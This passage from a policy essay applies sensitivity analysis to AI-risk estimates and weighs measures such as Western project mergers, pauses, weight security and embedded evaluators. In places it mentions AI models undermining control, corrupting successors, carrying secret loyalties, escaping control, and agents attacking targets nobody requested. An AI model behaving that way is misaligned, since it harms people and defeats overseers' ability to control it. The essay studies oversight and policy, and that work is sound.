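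The last column instead assumes a 50% chance that nobody can align a superintelligence, however careful they are. This halves every chance of survival and again gives 55% for the US. Every option loses half its value, so the break-even chance stays at 13%. Two people who both say 55% can therefore still disagree about a joint project, because one thinks extra care would prevent most catastrophes and the other thinks it would prevent few.

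P(doom) matters less when the risks change together. Lowering only the American risk to the sceptics' 0.12% raises the break-even chance to 32%, while raising only the American risk to 55% lowers the break-even chance to zero. If the odds of all four risks change by the same factor, the break-even chance ranges only from 20% to 7%.

A real estimate can still fall within that range. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause if the US wanted one today. If an attempt to set up a joint project had the same chance of success, giving up the race to try would be worth it on the high estimates but not on the low ones.

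### Combinations that single changes miss

Statisticians have long criticised changing one input at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument against it. Suppose three uncertain inputs are the dimensions of a cube, with the best guess at the centre. Moving one input to its highest or lowest value leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the tested points lie inside a ball that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube.

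With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube. The race model has eight inputs (four risks, three values for the future and the chance that the US wins), so its ball fills 1.6%. Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, because it tests only points along a few lines within the ball.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why modellers still change one input at a time. If a modeller changes only one input, any change in the result must come from that input. Changing all the inputs together may also show that a policy could bring either large gains or large losses, which the person who commissioned the analysis may not want to hear.

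They make an exception for linear models, in which separate effects add up. The race model is linear in its four risks, so someone could raise each risk separately and add the results. Raising the American risk and the risk from a Chinese winner lowers the value of racing by 0.43, and raising the risk from a China that is not racing lowers the value of ceding by the same amount. The mistake in the 55% test was to stop after the first of these changes.

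In Bostrom's simple model of when to launch superintelligence, the effect of changing two estimates together isn't the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. If the risk falls by 10% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 50% adds almost nine years to the best wait. But someone who thinks alignment is hard might expect both a higher starting risk and a slower decline, which makes waiting less useful. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even with a starting risk of 50%.

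Variance-based measures can detect such interactions because they move all the inputs at once. Variance is a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, define two measures for a result Y and an input X, where V is a variance and E an average:

first-order index = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y)

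total index = E(V(Y | every input except X)) / V(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned X. The total index is the share that would remain if someone learned everything except X. If the total index is larger, X interacts with other inputs.

For example, suppose a merger of Western AI projects either cuts misalignment risk by a tenth or, by provoking China, raises it by a tenth. Suppose the risk is either zero or 20%, and all four combinations are equally likely. The merger then changes the risk by −2, 0, 0 or +2 percentage points. The size of the risk has a first-order index of zero, because the merger's average effect is zero at either level of risk. But its total index is 50%, because someone who knew whether the merger helped or harmed would still need to know the size of the risk to calculate the change.

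The usual interpretation of these indices assumes that the inputs are independent, but estimates of AI risk often are not. One remedy is to treat a group of related inputs as a single input. A worldview bundle is a group of estimates that people tend to hold together because they rest on the same picture of how AI will develop.

### Evidence that estimates move together

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that future systems would try to preserve themselves and that development should be slower. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4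 on a five-point scale of agreement that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

The clusters are loose, though. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample.

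The 2022 survey about Carlsmith's chain of premises provides stronger evidence. Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the average risk estimate, evidently because people who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others.

The LEAP panel's forecasts also change together when experts imagine faster AI progress. The median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecast cybercrime losses in 2031 also rise, from $46 billion to $70 billion, counting only losses that victims report to the FBI.

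Faster AI progress would increase the benefits as well as the risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predict 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. An analyst who assumes rapid progress but raises only the risk estimates will therefore overstate the case for slowing down.

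These comparisons may leave out the most cautious view of AI progress. In November 2025, a critic of the panel's scenarios objected that even the slow one described something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If the critic is right, the forecasts compare two fairly fast scenarios, and readers can learn little from them about how the risks would look to someone who expects much slower change.

Correlations also affect how much a policy should lower a risk estimate. Alexander puts the risk that AI eliminates humanity at 20% and the chance of a good pause between the US and China at 40%. If the two were unrelated and a pause removed the whole risk, the risk would fall to 12%. He keeps his estimate near 20%, partly because a pause may only delay the danger and partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds where alignment would go well anyway.

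An example shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose half of possible worlds have a 5% risk and a 60% chance of a pause, while the other half have a 35% risk and a 20% chance of a pause. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but the remaining risk is 15% because pauses happen mostly in the low-risk worlds.

### What three worldviews imply

Kapoor and Narayanan describe one worldview in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy while people keep control of important decisions. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk and worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy. They call a worldview a "tight bundle" because its assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another.

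The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this would make such comparisons with earlier technologies irrelevant. It calls this disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A second worldview combines this expectation of fast progress with the belief that alignment is hard.

Alignment could also prove tractable even if AI progress is fast. AI systems would then do what their owners wanted, and the main danger would come from owners with harmful goals. Davidson's work on coups comes close to this view. Leaders in AI safety discussed it before their February 2026 summit, in memos arguing that concentrated power and lasting authoritarian rule might matter as much as alignment.

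The next table lists illustrative risks for each worldview and applies them to the policy cases. As before, the merger is assumed to cut misalignment risk by a tenth, cut misuse risk (set at 2%) by a fifth, and raise concentration risk by half. In the two rows on waiting, safety research is assumed to reduce misalignment risk by 10% a year.

| | Normal technology | Fast AI, hard alignment | Fast AI, tractable alignment |
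|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk | 0.12% | 55% | 5% |
| Concentration risk | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Merging Western projects | Adds 2.1 points of risk | Removes 3.4 points | Adds 9.1 points |
| Chance of success a joint project with China needs | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| Publishing frontier weights | Yes | Not for models that might escape control | Only if it weakens the leading company |
| Best delay if everyone waits | None | About 10 years | None |
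| Best pause if a rival continues | None | About 5 years | None |

Only the hard-alignment worldview favours the merger, and only if it slows the race. If the merger instead provoked China and raised misalignment risk by a tenth, it would add 7.6 points of risk. Under tractable alignment, the merger would break even only if it raised concentration risk by less than 4.5% in relative terms. That could happen if one company were going to dominate anyway, which is more likely when progress is fast.

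The 10% figure for the joint project assumes that an American power grab would destroy half the future's value. A 20% chance of a power grab therefore lowers the value of an American-led future by a tenth, from 0.95 to about 0.86. Changing this value alone would make ceding better than racing. But someone who fears power grabs in general should fear them in China too. If the Chinese-led futures lose the same proportion of their value, and the American misalignment risk falls to 5% while the other risks fall proportionally, racing is better than ceding. The calculation also assumes that a joint project would prevent anyone from seizing power, which its design would have to ensure. In the normal-technology worldview, the 20% chance of a power grab matters less because AI would be unlikely to let either country decide the whole future.

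People with different worldviews also disagree about publishing model weights, for similar reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan favour open models because they spread power and help defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that restrictions would delay dangerous abilities by only a few months. But releasing a model's weights could be disastrous if the model might escape control. Someone who mainly fears a coup should value dispersed power more highly, but older open models might do little to restrain the leading company.

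The delays in the hard-alignment column depend on a rate of safety progress that people who expect alignment to be hard may reject. The figures for a pause while a rival continues are based on a 20% yearly chance of losing the lead and a rival-led outcome that is 25% worse. If risk fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, the best pause would shrink from five years to two. A high P(doom) is therefore a reason for a long pause only for people who have some confidence that the extra time would help.

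Kapoor and Narayanan think compromise between worldviews is unlikely to work, because restricting access to AI helps against uncontrollable superintelligence but worsens the dangers AI poses if it is a normal technology. A planner can still weight the worldviews by how likely each is to be right. Using the table's numbers, the merger is worthwhile only if the planner gives the hard-alignment worldview a probability of at least 62%, assuming the rest is split equally between the other two.

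### Mixed views and missing combinations

Many people fit none of these bundles. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will change the job market slowly, but not their view that society can handle the dangers without extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their reply that the two questions are separate. Slow adoption by companies delays job losses, but an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for companies to reorganise.

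Alexander's estimates are mixed too. He expects AGI around 2034 and is more optimistic about alignment than most people who work on AI safety, but he is less worried about power grabs than people who hold the third worldview. He doubts that a chief executive could get away with a coup, and he thinks that even a successful dictator would probably leave most people well off.

Safety specialists' risk estimates also vary widely. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders at a summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so a person's AGI timeline only weakly predicts their P(doom). One commenter said the summit may have underrepresented several other schools of thought, including Pause AI, academic machine learning and researchers who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions.

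People are also uncertain within their own worldviews. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement among LEAP experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so each worldview should contain a range for every estimate.

Naming worldviews may turn them into fixed camps. Field notes that online arguments have become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. The views of Field's respondents barely changed after they read a short passage about AI risk.

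However, some of the division may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than people), 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Reading about the problem may change minds, or worried people may simply read more about it. The camps can also cooperate, as they did when members of both looked for shared conclusions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

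A more serious problem is that a short list of worldviews can omit the combination that turns out to be true. Someone might expect slow progress and negligible misalignment risk, as in the normal-technology worldview, but put misuse risk at 15% instead of 2%. The merger would then be worthwhile, because it would remove 3 percentage points of misuse risk and add 2.5 points of concentration risk. Someone who tested only the three worldviews would conclude that the merger is worthwhile only if alignment is hard.

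One way to find such cases is to combine assumptions systematically. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* combines fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development, and develops five scenarios with two endings each. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked forecasters about policies in four scenarios for 2030, though on average only five or six people answered each question. A longer list of scenarios covers more possibilities but leaves fewer forecasters for each.

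*The Economics of p(doom)* does something similar for a chain of steps to catastrophe. It gives whole sets of step probabilities that match well-known experts' overall estimates, which range from about 0% to almost 100%. However, Growiec and Prettner made up the step probabilities and linked them only loosely to what the experts believe.

A better method would be to ask each expert for every estimate a decision needs, including effect sizes, and run the calculation separately on each person's answers. This would preserve the real correlations between estimates without sorting experts into camps. The large surveys don't yet allow this. In the Delphi study, for example, experts gave probabilities only for the risks they knew about, and many therefore didn't estimate all three of misalignment, misuse and concentration of power.

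## Recommendations that hold across the range

A planner who can't choose between worldviews has good reason to look for policies that are right under all of them. The cases examined so far contain very few such policies. Estimates of misalignment risk in the table range from the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% to the 55% that the 2024 race model's author believed, although the two figures use different definitions.

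| Choice | Estimate that decides it | Break-even point | Estimates people hold | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank misuse above concentration of power | How much worse a concentration catastrophe would be | 1.17 times as bad | Could differ by a factor of ten | Yes |
| Merge the Western AI projects | Misalignment risk | 21% (2% to 92% for other effect sizes) | 0.12% to 55% | Yes |
| Stop racing and seek a joint project with China | Chance that China agrees | 13% (43% if the US would usually win) | About 10% to 20% | Yes |
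| Negotiate while still building | Chance that China agrees | 0%, if the talks do no harm | About 10% to 20% | No |
| Publish a frontier model's weights | Yearly benefit | $80 billion ($1.4 billion to $800 billion on other assumptions) | Roughly $20 billion | Yes |
| Have everyone wait before launching superintelligence | Misalignment risk | 19% (0.9% if only humanity's survival counts) | 0.12% to 55% | Yes |
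| Pause while a rival continues | Misalignment risk | 32% (9% if a rival's lead would do little harm) | 0.12% to 55% | Yes |
| Adopt testing rules that delay the leader by six days | Misalignment risk | 1.6% | 0.12% to 55% | Yes |

(The last row supposes that the rules cut misalignment risk by a twentieth, and otherwise uses the assumptions behind the 32% in the row above.)

Negotiating with China while continuing to build AI is the only option whose break-even point falls outside the range of disputed estimates. People disagree as much as ever about how China would respond, but a country that keeps building loses almost nothing by proposing an agreement.

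Someone who puts misalignment risk at 0.12% should reject the testing rules if reducing that risk is the rules' only benefit, even though they would delay the leader by less than a week. That person may have other reasons to accept them, since anyone who expects AI to develop like earlier technologies has little reason to think that losing six days of the American lead would matter much.

### Always worthwhile or always first

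A policy can be worth having under every set of estimates without being the top priority under all of them. Suppose a government can afford only one of four equally expensive measures. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each measure would remove under the three worldviews from the previous section, assuming that misuse risk is 2% in all three and that all catastrophes are equally bad.

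| Measure | Normal technology | Fast AI, hard alignment | Fast AI, tractable alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts misalignment risk by 10% | 0.012 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Cuts misuse risk by 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cuts concentration risk by 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cuts all three by 9% | 0.64 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

If each measure costs the equivalent of 0.01 points of risk, all four are worthwhile in all three worldviews. But no measure that acts on a single risk can rank first in all three. For example, the concentration measure would have to remove 5.5 points from a risk of only 5% to overtake the misalignment measure in the hard-alignment column.

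The broad measure ranks first across the whole range of probability estimates, but only because it cuts each risk nearly as much as the specialised measures do. If it cut each risk by 5%, it would not rank first under any of the estimates. Governments can usually take several low-cost measures at once, so the ranking matters mainly for allocating scarce resources, such as people who know how to evaluate a frontier model.

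### Five candidates

The five measures below all require little compared with a merger or a long pause. Each would still be a mistake under some estimates.

| Measure | Lowers | Could raise | Main cost | Estimate that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Misuse, and perhaps misalignment | Concentration | Slower work inside companies | How much it strengthens a monopolist |
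| DNA synthesis screening | Misuse | Almost nothing | Delays for biologists | How likely attacks are and how many it stops |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | All three | All three, if they replace stronger rules | Scarce experts | The chance that they replace stronger rules |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reporting | All three | Misuse, if reports reveal weaknesses | Checking false reports | How many people still see what happens |
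| Preparation for a verifiable pause | Misalignment | Concentration | Monitoring | How easily someone could abuse the new powers |

Better security lowers misuse risk by making models harder to steal. It may also reduce racing. Forethought points out that a country whose rival might steal its models has a smaller lead than it seems to have, and so has more reason to hurry.

Security also protects a would-be monopolist, so it could increase concentration risk. Suppose it cuts misuse risk from 2% to 1.8% and does nothing about misalignment. A relative increase in concentration risk of 4% would cancel that gain if the risk starts at 5%, and an increase of only 1% would cancel it if the risk starts at 20%. These margins are narrow, and nobody has measured how much security affects concentration risk.

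Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. This would give rivals capable models without giving them to terrorists. Forethought also recommends research to make security cheaper, so that several companies could protect themselves and the West would have one less reason to merge them.

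Screening DNA orders has the fewest side effects of the five. Whether it is worthwhile depends on its price. On Righetti's figures, preventing a tenth of the deaths from deliberate epidemics is worth about $1.75 billion a year if AI gives attackers no help, or about $12 billion if it helps them as much as Righetti assumes.

But a quarter of the forecasters in the laboratory study put the probability of a large outbreak at no more than a sixtieth of the median forecast. Dividing the expected harm by 60 leaves about $29 million a year, so they should reject a $100 million screening system unless it stopped at least a third of attacks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts who thought screening and model safeguards would remove most of the added risk were assuming that major economies required screening. A law in one country would do less, because attackers could order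 from another.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm while only the company uses it, for instance by corrupting its successor. Tests just before release could not have caught the summer's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Evaluators who work inside a company can also examine its monitoring and procedures, and might notice someone giving a model secret loyalties.

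Independent evaluators' access grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can remove a few defined kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

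OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

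In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

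Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects even the stronger arrangement. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. On this view, the evaluators could do harm by making real oversight look unnecessary.

Suppose evaluators prevent 5% of catastrophes, but their presence might persuade a government to drop a law that would have prevented 10%. They do net harm if the chance of losing the law this way is more than 50%. P(doom) doesn't affect this threshold, because the benefit and the harm are both proportional to it. A sceptic and a worried forecaster who agree on how likely the government is to drop the law should therefore agree on whether the evaluators do more good than harm, leaving aside what they cost.

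The little evidence available weighs against displacement. NPR reports that METR's November findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Gyges is right that revocable access is a weak check, but that is a reason to require access by law, and evaluators' findings may help to get such a law passed.

### Whistleblowers, incident reports and the Paris Call

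Employees may see things that a visiting team misses. Suppose ten of them know about a plan to give a model secret loyalties, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance, that rises to 89%. If only two people know, protection raises it from 19% to 36%. Protection helps most while people still do much of the work, and it achieves nothing if the chief executive has already replaced the staff with obedient AI systems, as in Forethought's coup scenario.

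Governments and companies endorsed both parts of this measure, though not equally firmly, in the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The version published a day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

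The governments commit to confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. The wording on incidents is looser, as the signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and failures of control, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. A detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker until someone fixes it. That justifies delaying or restricting the details, but it's a poor reason to keep the incident itself from regulators.

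### Preparing for a pause

Of the five recommendations, preparing for a pause depends most on P(doom). If preparation raises the chance of a successful pause by 10 percentage points, and a successful pause would halve misalignment risk, then preparation cuts that risk by 5% on average. The inspectors, chip registers and shutdown powers involved could also help a government cripple its domestic rivals, so the table shows how large a relative rise in the risk of concentrated power would cancel the gain.

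| Misalignment risk | Concentration risk | Misalignment risk removed | Rise in concentration risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 2.75 points | 55% |
| 20% | 5% | 1 point | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.25 points | 1.25% |
| 0.12% | 5% | 0.006 points | 0.12% |

Someone with the estimates in the last two rows should oppose almost any new power to shut down AI development. But much of the preparation for a shutdown creates no such power. Researchers can work out how to detect a hidden training run, and governments can negotiate what would trigger a pause, without anyone gaining control over a data centre. This work is inexpensive and much easier to defend across the range of estimates.

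Under the Paris Call, developers promise mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. This hardly concentrates power, since each company controls its own mechanism, but it doesn't let rivals verify that a company has stopped.

Embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls them the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws that include evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. So someone who opposes a pause can still support many of the measures that would make one possible.

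Some advocates of a much longer delay have tried to address the danger to democracy in the same plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and requiring transparency, while spreading power across more companies and countries. It is uncertain whether one policy can both enforce a delay and spread power, because inspectors would have more places to watch if there were more developers.

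### Where the camps agree

People with opposed worldviews have already endorsed some of these measures together. At a workshop in July 2025, one author of *AI 2027* and one author of *AI as Normal Technology* looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found surprisingly few. That November, they and several of their co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk.

They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or a data centre. They want independent auditors to examine frontier models regularly during training, and they want stronger whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers. They also want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry and to watch for rapid AI progress that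 a company is keeping secret.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls other than alignment to help manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as extremely important. Both sides can therefore support the same audits while disagreeing about how much the audits would achieve and where most of the money should go.

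The statement does not mention DNA screening, the security of weights or preparation for a pause, so it directly supports only two of the five candidates. Forethought partly fills the gap by recommending measures that are good whether there is one Western project or several, such as better security and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties. This tests a measure against the number of projects rather than a range of probabilities. But Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power and put misalignment risk below 10%, so their support comes from a third worldview. Independent scrutiny inside companies has the broadest backing, since it would serve all three groups' purposes.

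Agreement on broader aims is less useful. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benefiting from AI requires people to keep meaningful control over their lives and competing powers to remain stable enough to build a society in which that is possible. Few people would object to these conditions, but supporters and opponents of a merger could both claim to meet them.

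### Whether people agree only on weak measures

A critic could reply that such measures win support because they require so little. The 2026 agreements partly support this objection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of September's White House accord partly as "police yourselves". Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak, and that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Developers who signed it promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

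But the joint statement is considerably stronger than these agreements. It calls for mandatory transparency and regular audits during training. The wording became weaker when the companies that would have to comply helped write it. The objection therefore applies better to what governments and companies have adopted than to what the two camps agree on.

Another reply is that a modest measure can keep stronger ones available. The planner described earlier gains 3.03 points on average by slowing AI development now, or 4 by learning the truth first, provided slowing down is still possible by then. If there is a 30% chance that it won't be, waiting is worth only 2.8 points and the planner should slow down immediately. If secure weights, evaluators and a tested method of verification cut that chance to 10%, waiting is worth 3.6 points. The preparations then add 0.57 points over slowing down immediately,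 even if they prevent no catastrophe by themselves.

This works only if someone eventually acts on the evidence. If the government had only an even chance of slowing down when the evidence justified it, waiting would be worth 1.8 points. The planner would do better to slow down now, and the preparations would add nothing. Voluntary access is especially vulnerable because a company can end it when the findings become inconvenient. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. A law that kept evaluators in place and required someone to respond to their findings would address this problem better than another voluntary declaration.
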